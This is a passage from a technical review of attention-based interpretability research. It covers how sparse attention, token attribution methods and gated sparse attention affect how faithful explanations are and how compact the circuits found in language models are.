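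For input words, sparsemax lowered the correlation in four of the six comparisons, and in three of six when importance was measured by deletion. The paper's claim that the correlation falls as attention becomes sparser rests on a plot of many values of λ for IMDb only. On the other two datasets, the comparison between softmax and sparsemax is mixed.

The choice of correlation measure also works against sparse attention. Meister and colleagues used Kendall's τ-b, a version of τ that adjusts for ties. In a sparse row, all the words with zero weight are tied. Their importance scores usually differ, however, because the encoder gives nearly every word some influence. If *k* of a text's *n* words have distinct non-zero weights and no two importance scores are equal, τ-b cannot exceed

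√(1 − (*n* − *k*)(*n* − *k* − 1) / (*n*(*n* − 1))).

For a review of 179 tokens with 20 in the support, the limit is about 0.46, even if the attention weights pick out the 20 most important words and rank them perfectly. Softmax attention normally has no ties, so its limit is 1. The limit falls as λ rises and the support shrinks, so scores would decline somewhat even if the weights always fell on the right words.

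The limit is higher for short texts. For a 19-word sentence with five words in the support, it is 0.68. This may be one reason sparsemax did worst on IMDb, which has the longest texts. The paper doesn't report the size of the support, so we can't calculate how much of the decline comes from ties.

Ties also help to explain the near-perfect correlations for the encoder's vectors. A vector with zero weight contributes nothing to the output, so its gradient is zero as well. The same vectors are tied in both rankings, and every vector in the support ranks above them in both. High agreement is then largely a matter of arithmetic. (Deletion gave a correlation of only 0.15 to 0.25 for the transformer's vectors even with sparsemax, which is surprisingly low, and the paper doesn't explain why.)

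A more suitable test would be to delete every input word with zero weight and check whether the model's answer changes. This would show directly whether the remaining words are enough to produce that answer.

### The sign conflict

Meister and colleagues also asked whether sparse attention makes a model rely on fewer words, whether or not the attention map highlights those words. They calculated the entropy of the importance scores for all the words in a text. This entropy is low when a prediction depends on only a few words.

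It was high in every setting. They also reported how it changed with λ:

| Correlation between λ and the entropy of word importance | IMDb | 20News | SST |
|---|---|---|---|
| BiLSTM | −0.935 | −0.675 | −0.866 |
| Transformer | −0.830 | −0.409 | −0.810 |

A negative correlation means that the entropy of feature importance falls as λ rises. Since a larger λ makes attention sparser, importance should become more concentrated as sparsity increases. Meister and colleagues concluded the opposite, that this entropy "increases as we raise the degree of sparsity".

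The preprint and the published version of Meister and colleagues' paper have the same numbers and the same conclusion. The preprint's appendix has no further results for the entropy of word importance, so it doesn't resolve the conflict, and the publisher's online archive shows no correction. Misplaced minus signs in the table are unlikely to be the cause, because the correlation is also described as negative in the text.

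Perhaps the experiments used λ with the opposite sign from the paper's definition, so that a larger value meant denser attention. The conclusion about entropy would then be right. But if the IMDb plot used the same convention, the correlation between attention and word importance would rise with sparsity, which would contradict the paper's other main finding. Both conclusions can hold only if the table and the plot use opposite conventions.

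The comparison of softmax with sparsemax on IMDb mostly agrees with the paper's description of the plot, so the simplest explanation is that λ has its stated meaning and the sentence about entropy is wrong. If so, sparser attention went with more concentrated word importance. The correlations show how consistent this trend was, but not how large.

This correction removes one of the paper's arguments that sparsity makes attention a worse explanation, and ties weaken another. The correction wouldn't make sparse attention a good explanation, though, because a model could depend on fewer words while its attention map pointed to others. The finding that holds up best is that the encoder mixes words heavily under both kinds of attention, so a short list of positions doesn't give a short list of influential words.

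The choice of tasks also limits the result. Wiegreffe and Pinter had found that a BiLSTM hardly needs attention on 20News and needs it only a little on SST. All three tasks involve a single text, too. The review *Interpreting Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing* (2021) describes a study in which attention agreed with feature importance and human judgement on tasks that compare two texts, but was not a faithful explanation on single texts. Jain and Wallace's figures don't show such a clear divide, since their correlations for SNLI were about the same as for IMDb.

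### Guessing a model's answer from a few words

*The Explanation Game* (Treviso and Martins, 2020), published a year before Meister and colleagues' paper, reported a more favourable result using a different test, which treats an explanation as a message. A classifier reads a text and gives an answer, an explanation method selects a few of the words, and a second, much simpler model receives only those words, in no particular order. The explanation succeeds if the second model predicts the classifier's answer, whether or not that answer is correct.

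The classifiers were recurrent networks with softmax, 1.5-entmax or sparsemax attention. Each explanation contained the same number of words within a dataset, from four to ten. The table shows how often the second model guessed correctly, as a percentage:

| How the words were chosen | SST | IMDb | AG News | Yelp | SNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 69.4 | 67.3 | 92.4 | 58.3 | 75.8 |
| Largest gradient × input | 79.4 | 86.3 | 96.5 | 70.5 | 76.7 |
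| Largest softmax weights | 84.2 | 93.1 | 97.6 | 81.0 | 78.7 |
| Largest 1.5-entmax weights | 85.2 | 93.3 | 97.3 | 82.2 | 80.2 |
| Largest sparsemax weights | 85.2 | 93.3 | 95.9 | 82.5 | 82.9 |

Sparse attention did better than softmax on four of the five datasets. Most of the gains were small, but sparsemax gained more than four points on SNLI, the only task with two texts. On SNLI, the second model also sees the whole second sentence, which alone is enough to guess correctly about 74% of the time.

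Treviso and Martins warn that these scores are comparable only between explanations of the same classifier. The softmax, 1.5-entmax and sparsemax rows are each for a different classifier. If the sparsemax classifier relies more on obvious words, its answers will be easier to guess from any reasonable selection of words. The table is stronger evidence that softmax attention beats gradients, since those two rows are for the same classifier.

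Sparse attention can also determine how many words to include, by selecting every word with non-zero weight. On IMDb, sparsemax selected 12.9 words per review on average, and the second model guessed correctly 93.2% of the time. This is about as good as a fixed selection of ten words, and no one has to choose a cutoff. On Yelp, 1.5-entmax selected 60.6 words on average, which is a lot to read as an explanation.

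Treviso and Martins then replaced the second model with people. Two annotators predicted the labels of 200 texts from each of two datasets, seeing only the selected words. With five words from an IMDb review, they matched the classifier's answer 89.25% of the time for softmax and 89.0% for sparsemax. With four words from SNLI, they matched it 72.0% of the time for softmax and 68.25% for sparsemax, although the simple model had done much better with the sparsemax words (88.0% against 76.5% on the same texts). Showing the annotators every word with a nonzero sparsemax weight raised their score to 72.25%, but this took twice as many words.

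A success rate like this measures whether an explanation communicates the answer, which Treviso and Martins describe as a criterion of plausibility. Anyone shown the word "awful" could guess that a classifier had rated a review negative, even if the classifier had relied on something else.

A high score with the second model doesn't guarantee that people can guess the answer. Treviso and Martins also trained an explanation method together with the second model to make its guesses as accurate as possible. On SNLI, the second model then guessed 93.5% of the answers correctly, but people given the same words guessed only 58%. The explanation method had learned to signal the answer to the second model in a way that people couldn't follow, despite precautions against this.

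Treviso and Martins also argue that sparse attention is more faithful by construction, because the mechanism that selects the words also affects the decision. That would be true of attention over raw words, but their classifiers use recurrent encoders, so a word with zero weight can still affect the answer through its neighbours' vectors. Sparse attention can therefore select words that are informative about the answer without identifying all the words that caused it, so their results and those of Meister and colleagues can both be right.

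### Finding the right part of an image

In language tests, it is rarely certain which words a model should use. In *On the Interpretability of Attention Networks*, Pandey, Vashisht and Ramaswamy (2022) built an image task where the relevant input is known. Each example is a mosaic of nine small pictures. One shows a car, a plane or a bird, and the model has to identify which. The other eight show other things, such as dogs or ships, and don't affect the correct answer.

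One network scores each picture separately, an attention function turns the scores into weights, and a second network classifies the weighted average. Training reveals the right answer but not which picture it came from. Pandey and colleagues measured how often the relevant picture had the highest score:

| Attention function | Accuracy, averaging raw pictures | Right picture first | Accuracy, averaging learned features | Right picture first |
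|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 95.0% | 79.8% | 95.1% | 86.2% |
| Softmax with an entropy penalty | 94.8% | 80.0% | 95.4% | 83.6% |
| Sparsemax | 95.8% | 91.4% | 94.2% | 85.5% |
| Spherical softmax | 95.2% | 91.1% | 95.1% | 91.3% |

The clearest positive result for sparse attention came when the model averaged raw pictures. Sparsemax raised the share of correctly chosen pictures by almost 12 points with little change in accuracy. But the advantage disappeared when the model averaged features from the sixth layer of the scoring network. It was also absent in a simpler artificial task, where the softmax model ranked the right item first 77.8% of the time and the sparsemax model 77.1%.

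The advantage may come from the way raw pictures blend. An average of several photographs is hard to classify, so a model that averages them benefits more from concentrating its weight on one. Mixing between positions can't explain the advantage, because the scoring network processes each picture separately even in its sixth layer.

Sparsity alone doesn't explain the improvement either. Spherical softmax, which makes each weight proportional to the square of its score, did just as well on raw pictures and better on features. Its weights are exactly zero only when the score is exactly zero, and with features they were at least as spread out as softmax's. The entropy penalty made attention more concentrated but didn't improve results on raw pictures.

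Pandey and colleagues also constructed small examples in which a model always predicts correctly but ranks the relevant item first only about two thirds of the time. In one, the scoring network treats one of three classes as background. Whenever that class is present, attention goes mostly to irrelevant items, and the classifier learns to predict the class from an average of irrelevant items.

The classifier receives only the weighted average, and this attention map correctly shows what went into that average. The map is therefore a fairly faithful account of how the model reached its prediction, although a person would call it wrong because it highlights the background. Scores for finding the right picture measure whether a model attends where a person thinks it should, which can differ from whether its attention explains its answer.

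In the same paper, Pandey and colleagues compared attention in an image-captioning model with human labels, the boxes around objects in COCO images. When the model generated a word such as "dog", they measured the cosine similarity between its attention over 196 image patches and the box around the dog. The similarity averaged 0.54, compared with 0.24 for 20 patches chosen at random. It fell to 0.43 when they kept only the 20 patches with the most attention and weighted them equally.

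Making the map sparse after training made it match the boxes less closely, but this measure gives higher scores to maps that cover the whole object. If a box covers 80 patches, a map that selects 20 patches inside it can't score above 0.5, even though every selected patch is correct. The result doesn't show how a model trained with sparse attention would compare.

Human reactions are a poor substitute for either kind of test. In *Attention cannot be an Explanation*, Akula and Zhu (2022) looked only at tasks where attention agrees well with feature importance, and tested whether showing people attention maps made them trust and rely on a model more. They concluded that attention can't serve as an explanation. But even if people had trusted the maps, that would not have shown that the maps were accurate.

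### Testing attribution in large language models

In a large language model, the corresponding task, called token attribution, is to find which earlier tokens led the model to write a particular word or sentence. The direct way is to remove parts of the prompt and measure how much the probability of the output changes. Testing each of a thousand tokens separately takes a thousand runs of the model and can still miss passages that duplicate each other.

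Attention weights take almost no extra compute by comparison, since the model calculates them anyway. But a large model has hundreds or thousands of heads, and many of them put most of their weight on a sink, so a simple average of the heads is misleading.

*Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) presents a method that learns how much to rely on each head. If *a*ₕ(*j*) is the weight that head *h* gives to token *j* while the model writes its answer, the estimated influence of the token is

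influence(*j*) = Σ θₕ *a*ₕ(*j*),

with one learned coefficient θₕ per head. The training data come from deletion. The researchers remove parts of many prompts, record how the output changes, and choose the coefficients that best predict those changes. After that, the method needs no further deletions for a new prompt.

Suppose one head gives three tokens weights of 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05, and another gives them 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1. The average makes the first token look most important, at 0.5 against 0.425 for the second. If deleting the first token never changes the prediction, training will push the first head's coefficient towards zero, and the second token will have the highest combined weight.

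The method performs about as well as approaches that delete many parts of each new prompt, with much less computation. Attention weights therefore contain enough information to predict the effects of deletion, provided that something other than the weights shows which heads to trust. This fits evidence from 2019 that attention in small classifiers is informative but unreliable. The attention map becomes raw data for an explanation that researchers check by deleting parts of the prompt.

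Attention weights averaged over heads can also fail to distinguish a model's failures from its successes. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) examines why language models sometimes use a word they were told not to use. In the cases with the strongest pull towards the forbidden word, where most failures occurred, the average weight on "Do not" was 0.006 in both failures and successes. The average weight on the forbidden word in the instruction was 0.011 in failures and 0.012 in successes.

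The paper describes attention weights as a routing signal, which doesn't directly show how a model uses information. These figures are averages over all heads, so a few heads could still differ between the two outcomes. A method that learned a coefficient for each head might find such heads.

Other work attributes an output to the model's components rather than to its input. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) compares methods for finding the attention heads and feed-forward blocks behind a behaviour, in models including Llama and Qwen. It scores each method by how well the model performs with only the components that method selects. The comparison includes methods that learn which components to keep and methods based on gradients.

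That paper compares two gradient methods, and the results are relevant to the older tests. The simpler method multiplies each component's activity by its gradient. Integrated gradients, which is slower, averages gradients over several steps between a baseline input and the real one. On four grammar tasks, the simpler method scored between 1.10 and 1.26, almost the same as integrated gradients. On four arithmetic tasks, the simpler method scored 0.14 every time, while integrated gradients scored between 0.91 and 1.20.

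A gradient taken at a single point can thus be reasonable on one task and almost useless on another. Jain and Wallace relied on such gradients for part of their evidence, as did Meister and colleagues, and both groups said that feature importance isn't a ground truth. A low correlation between attention and a simple gradient may reflect a fault in either one, so tests that delete or replace something and check the output deserve more weight.

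Researchers could run such a test on sparse attention with the one-billion-parameter models that Gonçalves and colleagues trained, since these come in softmax and α-entmax versions with similar accuracy on short texts. For each version, they could learn one coefficient per head and test how well the weighted maps predict the effect of deleting passages from new prompts. They could also delete the passages that get zero weight from every head with a large coefficient. If sparse maps are better explanations, those deletions should hardly ever change the answer, and the softmax version would need an arbitrary cutoff on its weights to do as well.

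## Does sparse attention give language models simpler circuits?

The text classifiers in the last section had only one row of attention weights. A language model has many layers of heads, so a single attention map covers only a small part of what it computes. Draye and colleagues asked whether sparse attention makes it easier to find the whole circuit behind a behaviour. In the 2026 revision of their paper, they closed more than 99% of the attention edges in two existing language models with little loss of accuracy. The circuits they then found had fewer heads and far fewer edges. Part of this reduction follows automatically from closing the edges, but the drop in heads is harder to explain that way.

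### Training a model to close its edges

Draye and colleagues took a finished softmax model, put an on/off gate on every edge, and continued training it. The gate between reading position *i* and position *j* is

*A*ᵢⱼ = 1 with probability sigmoid(*q*ᵢ · *k*ⱼ), and 0 otherwise,

where *q*ᵢ is the query and *k*ⱼ the key. The head's output at position *i* is

Σ *A*ᵢⱼ *p*ᵢⱼ *v*ⱼ,

where *p*ᵢⱼ is the ordinary softmax weight and *v*ⱼ is the value. A match of 3 opens the gate about 95% of the time, a match of 0 half the time, and a match of −3 about 5% of the time. Lowering every match in a row by the same amount leaves the softmax weights unchanged but closes gates, so a head can switch itself off.

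The gates are random during training so that the penalty has a gradient, as in Voita and colleagues' experiment on removing heads. But here each gate depends on the tokens.

A penalty on open gates would eventually close all of them, so Draye and colleagues also set a cap τ on the model's prediction loss. (This τ has nothing to do with the threshold in α-entmax.) Training minimises

expected number of open gates + λ(prediction loss − τ),

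and adjusts λ as it goes. When the loss is above the cap, λ rises and accuracy matters more. When the loss is below the cap, λ falls and the model closes more edges. In one run the loss jumped after about 100,000 steps, and the pressure to close edges eased until the model recovered.

The researcher therefore decides how much accuracy to give up, and training reduces the number of edges as far as that limit allows. With top-k selection, which Draye and colleagues rejected, the researcher instead fixes the number of edges per row, and the loss of accuracy depends on that choice.

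Their two-digit addition model shows what they hoped to see. When it adds 27 and 15, the first-layer position for the units digit of the answer attends to the 7 and the 5, and the position for the tens digit attends to the 2 and the 1. In the second layer, the model attends to the 1 carried because 7 + 5 is more than 9. It doesn't use that connection when there is no carry, so a reader can tell from the map whether the model carried.

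### A world model with known answers

*SPARTAN* (Lei, Schölkopf and Posner, 2024) had already used these gates and the cap on the loss in a world model, a transformer that predicts how the objects in a scene will move. All three authors later worked on the language-model paper. In SPARTAN, each token stands for an object, and an open edge from a ball to a paddle means that the paddle's next position depends on the ball.

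They argue against reading ordinary attention because a softmax model can predict the paddle's movement as long as the ball gets some weight. Training doesn't require the ball to get the most weight, so a cutoff may keep irrelevant objects and exclude the ball. With penalised gates, an unnecessary edge adds to the penalty and a missing one makes the prediction worse, so the model with only the correct edges should have the lowest total of penalty and prediction error.

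Information can also travel indirectly, from object 1 to object 2 in the first layer and from object 2 to object 3 in the second. To catch this, Lei and colleagues penalised paths. With *A*¹ and *A*² as the tables of open gates in two layers, and *I* as a table that connects each object to itself (for the skip connection), the number of paths between each pair of objects is

(*A*² + *I*)(*A*¹ + *I*).

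This example has two open edges but three paths between different objects: 1 to 2, 2 to 3, and 1 to 3 through 2.

Lei and colleagues tested SPARTAN in simulators, where the objects that affect one another are known, and counted the differences between the learned graph and the true one. In a version of the game Pong, SPARTAN's graphs had 1.51 errors on average, compared with 6.37 for an ordinary transformer, even though they chose the cutoff that gave the ordinary transformer its best score. In a physics simulation with balls, ladders and cannons, the figures were 1.17 and 6.29. SPARTAN also predicted movement slightly better in both. For real traffic, they compared the graphs with human judgements of which vehicles mattered, which they call subjective, and the gap was smaller (6.84 against 10.6).

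This is the best evidence that the few connections penalised gates find are the right ones. Nobody has a list of the correct connections in a large language model to check against. The simulated scenes were also easier, because the model received each object as a separate token, while a position in a language model soon holds a mixture of information from several words. Draye and colleagues also changed the penalty. They applied it to the edges in each layer without counting paths, so their training adds no extra penalty for indirect routes.

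### How sparse the language models became

Draye and colleagues retrained GPT-2 small and OLMo-7B, an open language model with seven billion parameters:

| Model | Length of training texts | Edges still open | Original loss | Cap on the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 64 tokens | 0.22% | 3.48 | 3.50 |
| OLMo-7B | 512 tokens | 0.44% | 2.25 | 2.29 |

A rise of 0.02 in the loss lowers the typical probability the model gives to the correct next token by about 2%, and a rise of 0.04 lowers it by about 4%. OLMo also stayed close to its original scores on standard benchmarks. Each model took one or two weeks on a single graphics processor, which many university groups can afford.

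In a 64-token text, an average row has 32.5 visible tokens. If 0.22% of the visible edges are open, there is one open edge for every 14 rows, so at least 93% of GPT-2's rows are empty. OLMo's rows are longer and average about one open edge each.

Neither top-k nor α-entmax could make GPT-2 this sparse, because both keep at least one token in every attention row. On a 64-token text, one token per row is already 3.1% of the visible edges, 14 times as many as the gated model uses. Most of the extra sparsity therefore comes from allowing heads to attend to no tokens.

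That should also reduce the need for attention sinks, and it does. In the original GPT-2, attention to the first token rises after the early layers and stays high. In the sparse version, it occurs mostly in the first three layers and is close to zero from the sixth layer on.

The training texts were short, so they don't show whether the method works on documents of realistic length. In a preliminary test, the researchers retrained Llama 3.2 1B on texts of up to 8,192 tokens, again with about 0.4% of the edges open. The sparse model found facts hidden in long texts 91.9% of the time and hidden passkeys 92.2% of the time. A dense version with the same extra training scored 91.8% and 92.5%, so the sparse model seems about as accurate at this length. However, the researchers compared circuits only in GPT-2 and OLMo on short prompts, and they describe interpretability on texts of 64,000 tokens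 or more as an open problem.

### Fewer heads for familiar tasks

To find out whether the sparse models had simpler circuits, Draye and colleagues used tasks that earlier researchers had studied in dense models. One task is to complete "The demonstrations lasted from the year 1363 to 13", where any ending from 64 to 99 makes sense. A matching prompt changes the first year to 1301, which makes many more endings valid. The researchers swapped parts of the model's activity between the two prompts to measure how much each head or edge contributed to the preference for valid years. They then ranked the components and counted how many of the top ones they had to keep intact, with the rest swapped, to recover 90% of the preference.

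GPT-2 did this task and the indirect-object task ("Mary and John went to the shop"). OLMo did a longer version of the indirect-object task and a task of finding the right argument name for a Python function's description. Across these tasks, the sparse models needed 1.4 to 4.5 times fewer heads and 5.4 to 97 times fewer edges than the original models.

The most striking example is a copying task. The prompt is a string of letters followed by the same string with its last letter missing, and GPT-2 has to supply that letter. The prediction depends on 61 heads in the original model and 9 in the sparse one. Those 9 heads also have cleaner attention maps, in which each token attends to one earlier position at a fixed distance, as one would expect of induction heads. But this is a single prompt, and the almost sevenfold reduction in heads is larger than on any of the other tasks.

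Ranking components separately for each prompt can also make circuits look small, because each prompt's circuit can leave out heads that matter only for other prompts. Draye and colleagues repeated the test with a single ranking for all prompts in the task. The sparse models again generally had smaller circuits than the dense ones, so the choice of ranking doesn't explain the result.

### How much of the reduction is arithmetic?

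A circuit can't contain more edges than the model has open. On a 16-token prompt, GPT-2's 144 heads have 19,584 visible edges between them. With 0.22% open, only 43 are left. If the dense model needed 1,000 edges to recover 90% of its preference, the sparse circuit would be at least 23 times smaller, whatever the remaining edges did. (The share of open edges could be higher on short prompts, which would loosen this limit.)

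So a 97-fold reduction in edges mostly reflects the fact that training closed edges. The reduction is still informative, because the model predicts nearly as well using only the few edges left, but it is weak evidence that the model's computation has become simpler. The share of open edges that a task needs would be more informative. If a task needs five of 43 open edges, its circuit is a small part of the model, whereas a circuit that needs 40 includes nearly all the edges that training left open.

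The number of heads is better evidence, because the penalty applies to edges and doesn't reward the model for using fewer heads. The sparse GPT-2 has about 660 open edges on a 64-token text, or between four and five per head, and could have spread them evenly. The number of edges also limits the number of heads, since 43 edges can belong to at most 43 heads, and a head with no open edges is automatically left out of the circuit. Several heads in the sparse GPT-2 were almost entirely inactive on an indirect-object prompt. But the copying prompt is longer than 16 tokens and has more open edges, so the number of heads didn't have to fall to nine.

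A reduction of 1.4 to 4.5 times is moderate, and some of it could come from the extra training. The sparse GPT-2 had 1.2 million more training steps than the original model used in the circuit comparison. A dense GPT-2 with the same extra training but no penalty would be a fairer comparison, as in the long-text test with Llama.

The idea that a smaller circuit is easier to understand is also an assumption. Draye and colleagues counted components and examined a few cases themselves, but they did not ask other people to interpret the sparse and dense circuits. Small circuits do have a practical advantage, whether or not people find them easier to understand. Proving that no part of a circuit is superfluous requires testing every subset of its edges, and a computer can test the 8,192 subsets of a 13-edge circuit but not the 2⁴⁰⁰ subsets of a 400-edge one.

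### Tracing features through attention

The circuits described so far consist of whole heads, and a head may have several roles. An attribution graph instead uses features to describe how the model makes one prediction. To build one, researchers train a cross-layer transcoder, a separate network that imitates the model's feed-forward networks. It does this with a large set of features, only a few of which are active at a time. The graph's nodes are the features active on the prompt, and a link between two of them shows how much the first directly raises or lowers the second's activation.

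Features at different positions can influence each other only through attention. But as Barez and colleagues explain, the method holds the attention weights fixed while it measures the links between features. The graph might show that a feature for "large" raises the probability of "small" three positions later without showing which heads carried the information.

Draye and colleagues fill this gap by blocking one head or edge at a time in the calculation:

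contribution of a component = total influence − influence with the component blocked.

If a link has a strength of 2.0, and blocking a head reduces it to 1.5, the head contributes 0.5. This calculation is slow in a dense model because every edge in every head might contribute a little. In the sparse model, a closed edge contributes exactly zero, so the program can skip it. The time per graph fell from several hours to several minutes as a result.

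They compared ten graphs from each version of GPT-2. The sparse model needed 16.1 times fewer edges and 3.4 times fewer heads to account for 90% of a typical link. The caution about counting edges applies here too, and the figure for heads is close to those from the earlier tasks. Whatever the explanation, the time saved lets researchers examine many more predictions.

Their main example is the prompt *The opposite of "large" is "*, which the model should continue with "small". The researchers removed the minor features, leaving 82, most of them in four groups: opposition, size, text in quotation marks, and the answer itself. Five edges in late layers carry 80% of the influence from the size features to "small", and all five run directly from "large" to the end of the prompt. In the dense model, it takes more than 40 heads to account for the same share.

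The researchers then asked why those heads attend to "large". The keys there respond to features for both size and opposition, so earlier layers have already combined information from "opposite" and "large" at that position. The queries at the end of the prompt respond mainly to the quotation marks. On this account, the heads find the word whose opposite is needed and turn "large" into "small" as they move the information to the end of the prompt.

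This explains where the heads attend, why they attend there and what they pass on, which an attention map alone can't do. However, some of the feature labels seem imprecise. The sample texts for one "opposite" feature centre on the word "wider", and those for one "large" feature centre on "full". The contributions also come from a simplified version of the model with fixed attention weights. Blocking the five edges in the real model and checking whether "small" disappears would test the account more directly.

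Barez and colleagues add that transcoders only approximate the feed-forward networks, so a graph may miss part of the mechanism. The replacement for this prompt scored 0.82, where 1 would mean the features captured everything. Training a transcoder for OLMo-7B would have cost too much, so all the attribution results come from GPT-2, a small model from 2019.

### What a closed gate lets through

A closed gate stops a head from copying anything from a token, but the token can still affect the head's output because the gates act after the softmax and the remaining weights are not scaled back up. In this report's first example, a head at "sat" gave "The", "cat" and "sat" softmax weights of 0.09, 0.67 and 0.24. If only the gate for "cat" is open, the output is 0.67 times the value of "cat". Deleting "The" from the row raises the weight on "cat" to 0.73, even though the gate for "The" was closed.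 Under α-entmax, removing a token with zero weight does not change the other weights or the output.

Closed tokens have a limited effect because they change all the open weights in a row by the same factor. This can change the length of the head's output but not its direction. The length still matters when the model adds the output to the other information at that position, and the many closed tokens in a long text could together affect it.

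Attribution graphs miss this effect because they hold the attention weights fixed. Draye and colleagues give a closed edge a contribution of exactly zero, but this measures only what the head copied from the token. The token could still have changed how strongly the head copied from other tokens.

By the same reasoning, attention sinks may not have disappeared. The softmax could still give most of its weight to the first token, and a closed gate could then remove that weight. The final map would show no sink, but the first token would still reduce the weight available to the others. Checking the weights before the gates are applied would show whether the sink is still there.

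### A simpler model or a different one?

A nine-head circuit found in the sparse GPT-2 may not be the one the original GPT-2 uses to copy letters. Draye and colleagues compared the two models on the indirect-object and year tasks and found that 40% to 50% of the most important heads were the same in both. The overlap between individual edges was only 5% to 10%, compared with 2% to 5% for heads paired at random.

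The researchers don't regard the change in circuits as a failure, because they wanted training to reorganise scattered computations into simpler ones. The difference hardly matters to a developer who plans to use the sparse model, because the circuits are those of the model in use. But if someone wants to explain a model that people already use, the sparse circuit is a hypothesis to test on the original.

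Senthil Kumar (2026) tackled this problem more directly in *Circuit Condensation*, retraining the model to perform one behaviour at a time with a smaller circuit. Edges here connect two components, such as an early head and a later one, whereas Draye and colleagues' edges connect two tokens. In each round, the method cuts the edges that seem to matter least and trains a small add-on to the model to reproduce the original output using only the remaining edges. It undoes the cut if accuracy on the task or on general text falls too far.

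Senthil Kumar tried this on four behaviours in eight models with up to four billion parameters. The circuits were on average 8.1 times smaller than those from the best method for searching an unchanged model, and smaller in 30 of the 32 combinations of behaviour and model. Without retraining, the same program found larger circuits in 29 of the 32. The improvement therefore comes mostly from changing the model, not from a better search. This supports Draye and colleagues' idea that behaviours are more scattered in ordinary models than they need to be.

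Retraining on the task without cutting edges also roughly halved the size of the circuits, a much smaller reduction. This makes the missing control in the GPT-2 comparison more important, because a halving would be a large part of a reduction of 1.4 to 4.5 times. However, Draye and colleagues trained on general text, which may do less to concentrate any one task.

On the indirect-object task, the retrained GPT-2 used 24 heads, 17 of which already had named roles in Kevin Wang and colleagues' circuit. A search of the unchanged model found a circuit with similar accuracy that used 61 heads, 36 of which had no named role. (The match with the 61 heads in the copying task is a coincidence.) The smaller circuit leaves out some backup heads, so it is enough for the task but doesn't fully explain how GPT-2 does it.

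Senthil Kumar also tested whether the small circuits describe the original models. Across all 96 runs, a circuit typically gave the same answer as the original model on 96.5% of new examples. The circuits also predicted the originals' mistakes better than equally small circuits from the unchanged models did. They scored 0.894 against 0.645, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, though only 11 of the 32 combinations allowed this comparison. Matching a model's answers and mistakes is good evidence of a shared mechanism, but two different mechanisms could also fail on the same hard cases.

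The circuits' small size also allowed stricter checks. Senthil Kumar tested every subset of edges in 19 circuits with up to 13 edges each. Eleven had no unnecessary edges, and most of the others had between one and three. Removing the circuits while leaving everything else in place cut accuracy on the indirect-object task from 99% to 52%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Removing the same number of random edges left accuracy at 98%. Draye and colleagues' 90% figure shows only that a circuit is sufficient for the task, not that the model needs it.

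However, each retrained model is simpler for only one behaviour. After a model was trained on the indirect-object task, its circuit for that task was typically 16 times smaller than before, but its circuits for the other three behaviours hadn't shrunk. With Draye and colleagues' method, researchers don't need to know the behaviour in advance, which matters if they are looking for behaviours that nobody has thought of.

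No independent group appears to have repeated the GPT-2 or OLMo experiments. *Circuit Condensation* is related work but does not replicate them. A late 2026 survey by Barez, Draye and colleagues discusses only SPARTAN and the language-model paper in its section on training models with sparse attention. The two papers share some authors, so the evidence for this method comes largely from one group.

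### Making other parts of the model sparse

Draye and colleagues list two main limits of their work. They added sparsity only after ordinary training, so they don't know whether a model trained with sparse attention from the start would develop different circuits. They also left everything except attention dense. Two other projects have made other parts of a model sparse, and both trained their models from scratch.

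Gao and colleagues at OpenAI made their model's parameters sparse by setting all but the largest in each matrix to zero after every training step, keeping fewer as training went on. The circuits they found were roughly 16 times smaller than those in dense models that predicted text about equally well. They could trace these circuits down to single neurons and the connections between them, which is much finer detail than a circuit made of heads provides. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) tests whether a single parameter can be explained on its own. A substantial share of the non-zero parameters could, a far larger share than in dense models.

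Making a model's parameters sparse has much greater drawbacks than making its attention sparse. Fewer non-zero parameters make a model easier to interpret but less capable. Larger models improve this trade-off, but Gao and colleagues had trouble keeping circuits interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero parameters. Training is also so expensive that they think it unlikely anyone will ever train a leading model this way. To partly address this, they trained sparse models together with "bridges", which translate between the sparse model's internal vectors and those of an existing dense model, but these results are preliminary. Draye and colleagues, by contrast, could make attention sparse in an already trained model with seven billion parameters and keep most of its ability.

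Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, made the neurons sparse. Their model has five layers and learned from simple children's stories. Each feed-forward network has 8,192 neurons, but only the eight most active can pass on a signal at each token. To measure how interpretable the neurons are, the researchers had a language model describe what activates each one, then use the description to predict whether the neuron would be active on new text:

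| Model | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| Guessing | 50.0% |
| Dense model with the same loss | 60.5% |
| Dense model with the same number of neurons | 66.7% |
| Model with eight active neurons | 86.6% |

The third row is a useful control because a model with more neurons could have clearer ones even without sparsity. Sparsity explains most of the gain, and width explains a small part. This measure also comes closer to testing readability than counting edges does, although the reader is another language model.

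The circuits in this model are small too. For "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", 11 neurons were enough to give "eat" 95% of its normal probability. With those neurons removed, "eat" kept about 20% of its normal probability, so other neurons can partly support the prediction. In 14 of 15 further examples, fewer than about 50 neurons were enough to reach 95%, and the median across the examples was 12.

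Korznikov and colleagues left attention dense, however, and their circuits count only neurons. Predicting "eat" depends on information about Jack's hunger that attention must carry from the start of the sentence to the end, and a list of 11 neurons doesn't show which heads carried it. Draye and colleagues, by contrast, simplify the routes between positions but need a transcoder to interpret the feed-forward networks. They suggest combining their gates with sparse parameters or similar methods. Researchers could try this with little compute by training a small model on children's stories with both sparse neurons and gated attention. They could then trace a prediction through both parts without an approximate replacement for either.
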